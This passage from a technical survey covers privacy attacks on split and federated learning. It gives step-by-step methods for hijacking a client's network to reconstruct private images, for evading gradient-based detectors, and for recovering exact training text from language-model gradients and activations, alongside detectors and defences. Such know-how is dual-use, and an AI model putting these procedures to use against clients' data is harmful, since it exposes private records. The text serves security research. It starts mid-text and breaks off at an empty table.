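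The server trains three networks: an encoder *E* that turns images into activations of the same size as the client's, a decoder *R* that turns those activations back into images, and a discriminator *D*. The discriminator takes the place of the server part. When the client sends the activations *f*(*x*) for a private batch *x*, the server does the following:

1. It runs a batch of auxiliary images *a* through the encoder and decoder, and adjusts both to reduce the mean squared error between *R*(*E*(*a*)) and *a*.
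2. It trains the discriminator to give values near 1 for the encoder's activations and near 0 for the client's, by minimising log(1 − *D*(*E*(*a*))) + log *D*(*f*(*x*)).
3. It computes the loss log(1 − *D*(*f*(*x*))), which is low when the discriminator mistakes the client's activations for the encoder's. It sends the client the gradient of this loss.
4. The client backpropagates that gradient through its own layers as usual, which makes its activations more like the encoder's.

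After enough rounds, the server decodes the client's activations, and *R*(*f*(*x*)) approximates the private images. Pasquini and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss, a variant of the losses in steps 2 and 3, because it makes training more stable.

Ideally, the server would train the client part to minimise the difference between *f*(*x*) and *E*(*x*), but it cannot compute *E*(*x*) without the private image. The discriminator checks only that the two collections of activations look alike. In principle, the client part could pass that check while giving one person's photograph the activations that the encoder would give another's. In the experiments, however, the decoded images matched the private ones. Pasquini and colleagues chose a small, simple encoder to give the client part an easier function to learn.

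### How well the hijacked network can be inverted

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, using the training images as the private data and the validation images as the auxiliary data. The server needed about 1,000 rounds to accurately reconstruct MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, about 2,000 for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, and about 3,000 for CelebA faces. With 64 images per batch, 1,000 rounds is little more than one pass over MNIST. Clients rely on the server to report how well training is going, so the server can keep them training until its reconstructions are good enough.

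Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, later scored FSHA's reconstructions from uninterrupted attacks. The average SSIM was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100. The attack was therefore much less accurate on CIFAR's varied photographs than on MNIST's digits.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a hijacking attack at four cuts and found that deeper cuts slowed it but hardly changed the final reconstruction error. SDAR, an attack that does not tamper with training, did much worse at deeper cuts. A hijacking server trains the client's part of the network to keep details that an honestly trained one would discard.

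The cuts in these tests were also wide. At the deepest cut, the client sent 16,384 numbers for each face image of 12,288 values. A much narrower cut should limit a dishonest server too, because the client part could not pass on the whole image however the server trained it.

### Auxiliary data that do not match

FSHA needs auxiliary data, but the data can differ considerably from the private images. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, using auxiliary images from UTKFace, which covers a much wider range of ages and ethnicities. The reconstruction error was almost the same as with auxiliary images from CelebA itself. Attacking UTKFace with auxiliary images from CelebA worked equally well and even reconstructed infants and greyscale pictures, which CelebA lacks.

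FORA's reconstructions of faces got worse by more under such a mismatch, perhaps partly because Pasquini and colleagues cropped and centred both face collections with the same tool.

Three other tests used auxiliary data with larger gaps:

- **A missing digit.** The server had no auxiliary examples of one of the ten MNIST digits. After 15,000 rounds, the error for the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than for the others. Zero was the exception, though its reconstructions were still accurate.
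- **Missing classes.** The private images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the auxiliary images from STL-10, which has ten. The reconstructions had altered colours and lacked some detail but still resembled the originals.
- **A small medical collection.** With only 900 auxiliary photographs of skin lesions, the server could reconstruct private images from a more varied collection of 10,015.

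### Attributes, SplitFed and hidden labels

To infer only one fact about each image, a server can replace the decoder with a classifier for that fact. It trains the encoder and the classifier together on labelled auxiliary images, then hijacks the client's part of the network as before. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to infer whether CelebA and UTKFace portraits showed a man or a woman. Accuracy passed 90% for every combination of private and auxiliary data, after far fewer rounds than full reconstruction needs.

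The server also tried to identify the person in each photograph from a collection of 40 people. It soon identified everyone correctly, whereas guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. But this attack requires labelled photographs of the same 40 people, so the server would already know what they looked like and would learn only which of them appeared in the private data.

The attack applies to SplitFed without changes, because the main server still sends the gradients that train the clients' parts of the network. Pasquini and colleagues suggest it might work better there, since the server receives activations from many clients at once and can train the discriminator on larger batches.

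U-shaped split learning does not prevent the attack either. The server can send arbitrary numbers to the client's final layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and return the discriminator's gradient to the client's first layers. A client might become suspicious if its loss never improved, so the server can also train an extra network on the client's activations and send that network's output to the final layers. The client then sees its loss fall as expected while the server continues to hijack its first layers.

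### Detection with false labels

Pasquini and colleagues thought clients would find FSHA hard to detect. SplitGuard, the first detector, relies on the fact that FSHA's loss does not use the labels. The client occasionally gives a batch random labels and checks whether the returned gradients change.

For the patient in the small network, the correct label of 1 produces the gradient (−0.48, −0.8). If the client sent the false label 0, an honest server would return (0.72, 1.2), which points in the opposite direction and is 50% longer. A hijacking server would return the same gradient for either label.

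In a real network, the client compares whole sets of gradients. Let *F* be the gradients from batches with false labels, *R* those from ordinary batches, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ a random division of *R* into two parts. Let θ be the angle between the sums of two sets, and *d* the difference between the average lengths of their gradients. The client computes

*S* = [θ(*F*, *R*) *d*(*F*, *R*) − θ(*R*₁, *R*₂) *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)] / [*d*(*F*, *R*) + *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)]

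and converts *S* to a score between 0 and 1. An honest server should score close to 1, because false labels change the gradients more than chance does. For a hijacking server, *F* is just another random sample of gradients, so *S* has no reason to be high. The client does not use the false batches to update its own layers.

Erdoğan and colleagues treated scores below 0.9 as suspicious and tested several rules for raising an alarm. The fast rule uses only the latest score, while the averaging rule uses the last ten. The voting rule divides all the scores so far into groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the group averages are too low. Every rule detected FSHA in all 100 runs on each collection. The table shows how often each rule raised a false alarm against an honest server, and how much of the first pass over the data an attacking server completed before detection.

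| Rule | False alarms: MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of first pass before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| Averaging | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| Voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |

When the fast rule detected the attack, the server's reconstructions were little more than noise. When the voting rule detected it, the CIFAR reconstructions still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals. A client training on digits could use the fast rule, but on CIFAR-100 that rule would stop nearly every honest run. The voting rule is more practical there, and its delay does less harm because the attack is slower on such images.

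SplitGuard made training on CIFAR-10 about 22% slower and did not consistently reduce accuracy. It also detected every attack by a server that averaged FSHA's loss with the real loss to make its gradients depend on the labels.

### Evading the false labels

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a server can find the false labels. In the paper's attack, SplitSpy, the server trains an honest network alongside FSHA. If the client labels a picture of a truck "cat", the honest network is likely to give "cat" a low probability. The server ranks examples by how badly their labels fit and treats the worst 10% to 40% as suspect, depending on how accurate the honest network is. It returns honest gradients for the suspect examples and hijacking gradients for the rest.

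The false batches then produce different gradients, which is how SplitGuard recognizes an honest server. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitSpy's scores were in the same range as those of honest training. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions had an SSIM of about 0.66, similar to FSHA's without a detector. If the client keeps the labels, the server can first infer them with one of the attacks on U-shaped split learning.

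### Watching the gradients instead

Fu and colleagues therefore proposed Gradients Scrutinizer, a detector that leaves the training data unchanged. It relies on the same difference between honest and hijacked training but uses only correct labels. In the small network, an honest server's gradient is a positive multiple of (−0.6, −1) for a sick patient if the prediction is below 1, and of (0.6, 1) for a healthy patient if the prediction is above 0. Gradients are thus similar only between examples with the same label. Under FSHA, whether two examples share a label should make much less difference to how similar their gradients are.

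The client measures the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients in a batch and combines three measures into one score: how far apart the average similarities of same-label and different-label pairs are, how much the two ranges overlap, and how smoothly the averages change over time. Smoothness helps because training against a discriminator is usually less stable than training a classifier.

Fu and colleagues offer a proof that the gap is zero on average for a hijacking server. But a gradient that doesn't depend on the label still depends on the activations, which may differ systematically between classes. The case for the detector therefore depends on its experimental results, which were good. It identified FSHA on all four datasets tested at the 59th training step, the earliest step at which detection was possible. The table gives the SSIM of sample reconstructions.

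| Images | When the detector raised the alarm | With no detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The detector also caught SplitSpy, and it caught FSHA in SplitFed. Fu and colleagues then designed four attacks to evade it, all of which made the gradients depend on the labels. One sent a mixture of 80% honest gradient and 20% hijacking gradient. On MNIST and CelebA, this looked like honest training at first. But the honest gradients shrank as the network learned to classify the images, which left the hijacking gradients dominant and exposed the attack. Mixing the gradients also weakened the attack. Even without a detector, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.43 instead of 0.70.

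Another attack alternated between ten honest steps and ten hijacking steps, which made the similarities change too abruptly. The detector caught all four attacks before they had reconstructed anything meaningful. However, Fu and colleagues plotted scores instead of counting false alarms over many runs, so their detector's false-alarm rate is hard to compare with SplitGuard's.

### Comparing with honest training

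SplitOut, the detector by Erdoğan and colleagues, does not need a theory of how labels affect gradients. Before training with the server, the client trains a copy of the entire network on 1% of its own data and saves the gradients. It then uses the local outlier factor, a standard method for finding outliers, to check whether the server's gradients fit in with the saved ones. This method compares the density of points around a gradient with the density around its neighbours. Honest gradients lie closer together than hijacking gradients.

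The client raises an alarm if most of the last ten gradients are outliers. In 100 runs on each dataset, SplitOut detected every FSHA and SplitSpy attack after about 1% of the first pass, or roughly ten batches. It detected 98% to 100% of attacks in which the server averaged the hijacking and honest losses. It raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but raised them in 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These rates are close to those of SplitGuard's voting rule, but SplitOut decides far earlier.

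SplitOut's disadvantage is that the client must be able to run the entire network, though only for seven to nine batches in these tests. The client must also know at least roughly the network's architecture. When the client used a smaller network than the real one, SplitOut still detected every attack, but it needed much more of the client's data to keep false alarms low on the CIFAR datasets.

### How much protection detection gives

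All three detectors were tested on attacks that start when training starts. A server could train the network honestly for a while before hijacking it. Erdoğan and colleagues warn that SplitOut might by then flag even honest gradients as outliers, because it compares them with gradients from the start of training. They say the earlier detectors share this limitation. It is also unclear how well FSHA would work on a client part that has already learned the real task.

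After training stops, the server still has the activations the client sent. With batches of 64, these cover nearly 3,800 images by the 59th step. The tests measured what the hijacker's own decoder could recover at that point, but a server could store the activations and try other attacks on them later.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, from April 2026, still presents Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut as defences against hijacking. *LightSplit*, published a month later, treats reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server as the main practical threat, because clients can detect hijacking and SDAR matches FSHA's quality without altering gradients. This priority is reasonable when the server has good auxiliary data. In SDAR's tests, however, the server had labelled images from the same collection as the client's, while FSHA needed no labels and tolerated large mismatches between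 the server's data and the client's. A server with poor auxiliary data may therefore still gain a lot from hijacking, and a client that runs no detector would not notice.

### A client that attacks other clients

Dishonest clients can cause harm without learning anyone's data. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, Khan and Michalas (2025) review attacks in which clients mislabel examples or plant hidden triggers in the network. They note that these attacks are hard to detect because the server never sees the raw data.

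Clients can also try to learn what other clients' data look like. Supporters of split learning had suggested that splitting the network would prevent the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, in which a federated client trains a generator against the shared model. Pasquini and colleagues adapted that attack to U-shaped split learning, where the dishonest client has the first and last layers and the server is honest.

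The client needs the network to evaluate its generated images, but it does not hold the middle layers. It can send the images through the normal protocol and use the returned gradient to improve the generator. However, the server also updates its layers at every step. If the client labels a crude generated image as a real 3, for example, the server's layers learn to accept such images as 3s, and the network becomes worse at evaluating the generator's output.

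The client avoids this by shrinking the gradient it sends. Suppose it should send −0.8 to a server whose layer has weights 0.6 and 1. It multiplies the gradient by 0.00001 and sends −0.000008. The server returns −0.0000048 and −0.000008, which the client multiplies by 100,000 to get −0.48 and −0.8, the values it would have received without the scaling. With plain gradient descent, the server's own update is 100,000 times smaller, so its layers hardly change.

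The dishonest client alternates between two kinds of step:

- **Improving the generator.** It labels generated images as the class it wants to copy, shrinks the outgoing gradient and enlarges the returned one. It uses the result to adjust the generator and leaves its own layers unchanged.
- **Improving the judge.** It labels generated images as a separate dummy class and trains the whole network on them normally, so that the network learns to distinguish them from real examples.

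Pasquini and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients and one dishonest client, on MNIST digits and on photographs of 40 people. After 10,000 training steps, the generator produced recognisable images of the chosen digit or person. As in federated learning, these images show only what a class looks like, so they reveal most when the class consists of one person's photographs.

The gradient trick depends on the client computing the loss. In plain split learning, the server computes it, so the client would need another way to keep the server's layers from changing. An honest server in the U-shaped form could look for unusually small gradients, but examples the network already classifies confidently also produce small gradients. The client can also shrink its gradients less, which makes them harder to notice but lets the server's layers change more.

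## Experiments on language models

Most of the attacks so far reconstruct images. An attacker can't try every possible image, but can get every pixel slightly wrong and still expose the picture. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has about 50,000 entries, so an attacker can try every token at a given position and check which one fits the observed gradient or activations.

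A single wrong token is nevertheless enough to prevent an exact copy of a document. If an attacker gets 99% of tokens right and the errors fall at random, about 72% of 32-token documents will contain no mistakes. That share falls to about 3% if the attacker gets 90% of tokens right.

Most organisations start with a published language model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own text, so attackers can also usually download the layers that a split-learning client started with. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* that fine-tuning leaves the features an attacker needs largely unchanged, which they call the "Not-too-far" property.

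Labels can also expose the client's text. A language model normally learns to predict the next token, so when a client trains on "patient denies chest pain", the labels are "denies chest pain". In plain split learning the client sends these labels to the server, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* points out that this amounts to sending the text. The server therefore needs a reconstruction attack only in U-shaped split learning, where the client keeps the labels, or after training, when there are no labels.

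### Searching for text that fits the gradient

The first attacks on text in federated learning adapted gradient matching. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The attacker adjusts guessed embeddings until the gradient they produce resembles the client's, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. TAG (2021) gave more weight to the layers closest to the input when comparing gradients. LAMP (2022) alternated this search with changes to the tokens, using a language model to keep the guesses fluent.

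In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) compared both with their own attack on short English sentences. Each cell in the table gives two scores out of 100, one for overlap in single words and one for overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. GPT-2 is a decoder, which processes text from left to right, while BERT is an encoder, which processes the whole sentence at once.

| Attack | GPT-2, 1 sentence | GPT-2, 8 sentences | BERT, 1 sentence | BERT, 8 sentences |
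|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 7 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 79 / 10 | 46 / 4 |
| LAMP | 73 / 43 | 9 / 2 | 90 / 52 | 53 / 13 |
| DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 68 / 49 |

When attacking BERT on single sentences, TAG recovered most of the words but few of the pairs of adjacent words, so the words were mostly in the wrong order. Against GPT-2, both older attacks recovered almost nothing once the number of sentences reached eight.

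### Testing every token in the vocabulary

DAGER tests real tokens instead of adjusting guessed embeddings. It uses the gradient of the first attention layer, where the model begins to combine information from different positions. That layer multiplies every token's embedding by the same weight matrices. As in SPEAR, the attack on whole batches of images, each column of these matrices' gradients is a mixture of the client's inputs, here its token embeddings.

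Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the client's text contained "patient", with embedding (1, 0, 2), and "denies", with embedding (0, 1, 1). The gradient might contain the mixtures (0.5, 0.2, 1.2) and (0.1, −0.3, −0.1). In both, the third number is twice the first plus the second. Every mixture of the two embeddings satisfies this rule, so the server can test the whole vocabulary against it. The embedding of "denies" passes, because 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. If "reports" had the embedding (1, 1, 1), it would fail, because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3 and its third number is 1.

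If the text had contained a third token that broke the rule, the mixtures would have filled all three dimensions and every token in the vocabulary would have passed the test. Real models have many more dimensions. The test works as long as the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of entries in each of its internal vectors. Petrov and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a random vector passes with probability zero.

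The server uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order. In a decoder, the vector that reaches this layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The server starts with a possible first token and tries each recovered token as the next one. It runs each candidate sequence through the first block of layers and repeats the test with the second layer's gradient. Only true continuations should pass, so the server can rebuild each sentence one token at a time. In an encoder, every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. This is why DAGER did worse on BERT with larger batches.

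With GPT-2, whose hidden dimension is 768, DAGER recovered batches of 64 short sentences perfectly, but word overlap fell to 30% with batches of 128. On longer film reviews, overlap fell from 98% with batches of 32 to 3% with batches of 64. With LLaMa-2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, overlap stayed above 98% with batches of 128 from each of three collections, so a larger model exposes more text per update.

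Local training gave little protection. Petrov and colleagues recovered 95% of the words in a client's 16 reviews even after the client had trained on them for 40 steps (ten passes in batches of four). They recovered about as much from LLaMa-2 when the client trained only low-rank matrices of rank 256. Summing the updates of many clients should protect better, since it can push the number of tokens past the hidden dimension.

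### A client that subtracts the sentences it has found

Clients in federated learning normally receive only such sums. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an honest-but-curious client can still extract other clients' sentences. The client has the parameters from before and after a round. Their difference, divided by the step size, is the average gradient, from which the client removes its own share. It then does the following:

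1. It lists the tokens that the others used. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only the tokens in the clients' text have a non-zero gradient in the input embeddings.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, keeping the best few partial sentences at each step. The output layer's gradient for a token contains the model's internal vectors for the phrases that came before it, so the client can estimate whether "chest" followed "patient denies". It also favours fluent sentences.
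3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and compares this with the average, token by token. It accepts a candidate if at least three tokens match at nearly the same scale, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again with the remainder.

A token's gradient matches well only if no other remaining sentence uses that token. Sentences with unusual words are therefore easier to confirm. Removing them makes other sentences easier to confirm, much as subtraction reveals further images in the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi.

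In one test with the model Pythia-160M, four other clients each held 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack's first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes found another 49, with no false ones. In the same set-up, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences from company emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. These updates contained 2.7 times as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. On updates with up to four times as many tokens as hidden dimensions, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly.

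The attack can exceed DAGER's limit because its success depends on the number of distinct tokens, so a repeated token counts only once. It also uses a wider layer inside the first block, which can separate more tokens than the hidden dimension would allow. Recovery still fell towards zero in the largest updates.

Shrikanth and colleagues report 100% precision, but this holds only for short texts. When they allowed 64 tokens per sentence, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct, and with 96 tokens, 67% were. Their comparison also understates the performance of DAGER, which recovered no exact sentences in any of their tests. In next-token training, the last token of a sentence serves only as a label, so DAGER cannot find it and scores zero on exact sentences even if it recovers every other token.

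The attack assumes that the server sends out a plain average of the clients' raw gradients and that the clients fine-tune all the weights. With low-rank adaptation, which normally leaves the embeddings fixed, the attacking client would lack the gradients it needs for the first and third steps. Recovery fell to zero with FedAdam, a server rule that rescales the change to each parameter, and at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. They designed the attack for models such as Pythia, whose blocks run the attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. On GPT-2, which runs them one after the other, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences over 12 tests, of which 38 were correct.

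### Why activations almost always determine the text

In split learning, the attacker has activations instead of a gradient. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce the same activations in a language model.

This is much easier to guarantee for text than for images because a vocabulary is finite. Suppose a client numbers its tokens, multiplies the numbers of two tokens by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and sends the total. With equal weights, the pairs (2, 3) and (4, 1) give the same total. With random weights, they do so only if 2*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 4*w*₁ + *w*₂, which requires *w*₁ = *w*₂ and so has probability zero. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many such coincidences, so with probability one none of them occurs. With real-valued measurements, some pairs give the same total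 whatever the weights are.

The proof for language models is similar. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic (particularly smooth) function of the weights. This function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing, for each pair of texts, weights that give the two texts different final activations. They also proved that, with probability one, no finite number of ordinary training steps moves the weights into that set.

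The theorem covers only decoders with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also fails if two tokens have identical embeddings. The proof does not cover rounded weights either, although tests on rounded models found no collisions.

Two texts could still have activations too close for an attacker to tell apart in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the activations of about five billion pairs of texts in each of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both far above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision. Splitting a language model at a later layer thus doesn't make the activations of different texts coincide, whereas the later layers of an image classifier can discard most of the picture.

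### Recovering a text with the client's weights

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack called SipIt, which requires the weights before the cut and the activations at every position. A split-learning server already receives those activations. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the client's layers until one produces the observed activation. The attacker then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in turn. A text of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* needs at most *T* × *V* trials.

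In practice SipIt tests far fewer tokens, because it uses gradients to choose which to try first. It exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

Recovery from noisy activations stays exact as long as the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The theorem applies even to the last token's activation alone, which must differ between any two texts, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient attack on that single activation to future work.

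*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a simpler attack, ActInv. It also uses the client's weights, but it adjusts guessed embeddings for all positions at once until they reproduce the observed activations. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token. The theorem does not guarantee that ActInv will succeed, because the theorem covers real texts and most of the vectors ActInv can try are not the embedding of any token.

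With five blocks on the client's side, ActInv nevertheless recovered over 99% of the tokens in patients' questions to doctors for most of the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Its lowest recovery rate was 92%, on the smallest Falcon3 model. On shortened prompts, ActInv matched SipIt's accuracy on Qwen3-8B and took 0.8 minutes per prompt, compared with SipIt's 4.9.

The position of the cut has some effect on ActInv once the client degrades its activations. When the client set the smaller half of them to zero, ActInv recovered 99% of the original tokens in general questions from Qwen3-0.6B with two blocks before the cut, and 70% with seven. Random noise offered less of a middle ground between privacy and useful answers. Noise of size 0.1 left 87% of the tokens exposed, while noise of size 1 stopped the attack but made the model's answers useless.

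### What the returned gradient adds

During training, the attacker can also use the gradients that cross the cut. BiSR, the attack by Chen and colleagues, first trains a decoder on the public version of the client's layers, then refines the decoder's guess until it fits both the activations and the gradients. Matching the gradients suits language models because the gradients depend on the labels, which are the same text as the input. The activations also reveal each token's position, so BiSR avoids the difficulty with word order that hampered TAG.

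In October 2026, Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much the gradients contribute. They cut GPT-2, which has twelve layers, after the third or sixth layer, fine-tuned it on 128 short documents, and attacked 256 others, each 32 tokens long. Their attacker observes the traffic without altering it and has a copy of the client's layers, but not the labels or the server's layers. A curious server would also have the latter. The attack has four steps:

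1. The attacker runs 32 public documents through its copy of the client's layers and fits a linear map from the activations back to the embeddings.
2. It applies the map to each observed activation and lists up to 32 tokens with the closest embeddings.
3. If it also sees the gradients, it replaces half of each list. The gradient at one position depends on the token that comes next, so it suggests candidates for the next position.
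4. It builds the text from left to right, always keeping the two versions whose activations best match the observed ones.

The table shows the results for both the version of the client's layers that anyone can download and the version the client has after training.

| Cut after layer | Attacker's copy | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact documents, activations only | Exact documents, with gradients |
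|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Trained | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 | Trained | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

Politis and Pappas chose the third row as their main test before running the study. In that test, the gradients added 3.17 percentage points to token recovery, with a 95% interval from 2.72 to 3.64, and nearly tripled the share of documents recovered exactly. When the attacker used the gradient of a different document, token recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly below the figure without gradients. The gain therefore came from the gradient's information about the text.

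Adding noise as large as the gradient still left token recovery at 96.83%. The server returns no gradients after training, so the activation-only columns also show the risk to a client that uses the model without training it.

In the main test, the first token was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions, and these errors made up more than half of those left once the attacker had the gradients. For the first token, there is no earlier gradient from which to get candidates. Among documents whose first token was right, the attacker reconstructed 70% exactly with gradients and 26% without. In about a third of the first-token errors, the guess differed from the original only by a leading space, which a reader would not notice, so the exact-document score understates how many documents the attacker could read in full.

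### Secret mixup and the choice of score

Politis and Pappas then attacked a defence called secret mixup. The client blends the true activation (weight 0.75) with a decoy from earlier training data (weight 0.25) and sends the result. For example, a true activation of (0.5, 0.3) and a decoy of (0.1, 0.7) give (0.4, 0.4). When the gradient comes back, the client corrects it for the decoy's share.

With the defence in place, no version of the attack recovered more than 1.48% of documents exactly, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, or about 27 to 29 out of every 32. Names were somewhat safer, with 48% to 66% recovered exactly, compared with 67% to 97% without the defence. Numbers had hardly any protection, with 94% to 96% recovered. In medical records, the defence could therefore hide some patients' names but leave nearly all doses and test results exposed.

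These figures are a minimum, because Politis and Pappas did not adapt the attack to the decoys. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, by 27% to 32%. They tested one other defence, which runs three copies of the server's layers in parallel and uses the median of their outputs. It protects training against tampering and barely reduced accuracy, but it changed token recovery by less than a percentage point.

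A second experiment varied where the server's layers begin. The server trained two, four or six consecutive layers, and both sides rounded everything they exchanged to eight bits. A simple decoder for recovering the text beat always guessing the most common token by 92 percentage points when the server's layers began at GPT-2's second layer, but by only two points when they began at the fourth. Starting at the fourth layer also raised the model's perplexity to more than 50 times that of a model trained without splitting, which left the model of little use. The starting layer also affected accuracy and leakage in Qwen3-0.6B.

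### What the two designs expose

Both designs can leak exact copies of text to an honest-but-curious server, though under different conditions. Only attacks on gradients gave exact copies of images.

Federated learning protects text better than split learning when there is a lot of it, because secure aggregation can combine clients' updates to cover more text than DAGER can handle, even if each client has little. More text gives no such protection in split learning. Split systems also stay exposed after training, whereas a federated client can run the finished model on its own device and send nothing.

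Split learning can give an attacker less information than federated learning does. A federated server always has the exact weights, whereas a split-learning server attempting SipIt or ActInv may have only the public version of the client's layers. Federated clients also receive a gradient averaged over everyone's text, which made the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues possible. A split-learning client receives gradients only for its own examples.

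None of these experiments attacked both designs with the same model and the same text. The results suggest that either design badly exposes a client with a few short documents. With many clients and secure aggregation, federated learning should expose less, at least while the total number of tokens far exceeds the hidden dimension.

### A client part that nobody else has

Split learning's advantage would be greater if the client's layers were secret, but ordinary fine-tuning does not make them so. In the main test by Politis and Pappas, an attacker with the public weights recovered 94.20% of tokens, compared with 94.81% for an attacker with the trained weights. Having the trained weights made more difference to the share of documents recovered exactly, especially in attacks using gradients, where that share rose from 38% to 59%. Their fine-tuning used only 128 short documents, and longer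 training might move the weights further from the public version.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a U-shaped system between a local client and a rented cloud server that depends on such secrecy. Cunningham argues that SipIt cannot work if the owner has privately changed the local layers, because the attack needs their weights. This is right for SipIt specifically. With unknown weights, many texts could fit the same activations, as many inputs did in the earlier example with hidden weights.

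An attacker does not need the model's weights if it has examples of activations paired with the tokens that produced them. Cunningham trained a small decoder on about 880 such pairs. It recovered 59% of tokens with two local layers, 44% with four, 45% with six and 35% with eight. These figures vary by about ten percentage points between runs. They probably understate what a determined attacker could recover, because the decoder processed each position separately and was trained on few examples.

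If the client's part of the network were private, an attacking server would therefore need matching pairs of text and activations instead of downloaded weights. It could get them from a colluding client with the same layers, or perhaps from standard phrases that it knows a client will send. Giving each client its own layers, as Pham and colleagues did for images, would stop the server from using a colluding client's pairs but not from using standard phrases.

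Cunningham expects that random changes to the layers would not stop an attacker who can retrain a decoder on the altered activations, and suggests fine-tuning to produce weights that no outsider has, but tested neither idea. The client would have to change its last layers too, because the server's output is only a few layers away from the words the model is about to produce.

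## Tests of added protection

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. A proof can rule this out, but only for the attackers and the kind of leak it covers. Differential privacy has such a proof for updates in federated learning. Most of the defences tested at the point where the network is split have no proof, or have one that covers less than it appears to.

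### Clipping and noise on updates

DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, clips each example's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit.

The nine gradient entries for the patient in the first section have a combined length of 1.61. With a limit of 1, clipping multiplies each entry by 0.62. Clipping alone does not protect the record, because dividing the second unit's weight entries (now −0.298 and −0.397) by its bias entry (−0.496) still gives 0.6 and 0.8. If noise then adds 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 to those three entries, the division gives 0.25 and 1.76. Clipping is still necessary because it limits how much any one record can change the result, so a fixed amount of noise can hide every record.

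Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and has a million equally likely candidates for that one. If δ is zero, the definition implies that the released result can multiply the probability of the true candidate by at most e^ε. The attacker's chance of being right is then at most 2.7 in a million with ε = 1, 148 in a million with ε = 5, and about 2% with ε = 10. An ε too large to prevent membership inference, where the attacker may start from even odds, can therefore still prevent reconstruction. This fits the bounds by Bourne and Allison, which ruled out perfect reconstruction even with ε above 10. A fact with only a few possible values, such as a gene variant, gets much less protection from the same ε.

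The guarantee protects clients from the server only if they add the noise before sending their updates. It also covers one record at a time, so for a patient with ten scans in the data, ε is effectively ten times as large.

### A 2026 comparison of defences

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026), Ren and Zhang compared several defences on ResNet-18 with three clients, batches of 16 and one local step per round. The network used sigmoid activations, which make it easier to attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SSIM of reconstructions by two attacks, where a lower SSIM means better protection. The CI-Net attack, from 2023, uses a large generator network in its search.

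| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Inverting Gradients (2020) | SSIM, CI-Net (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
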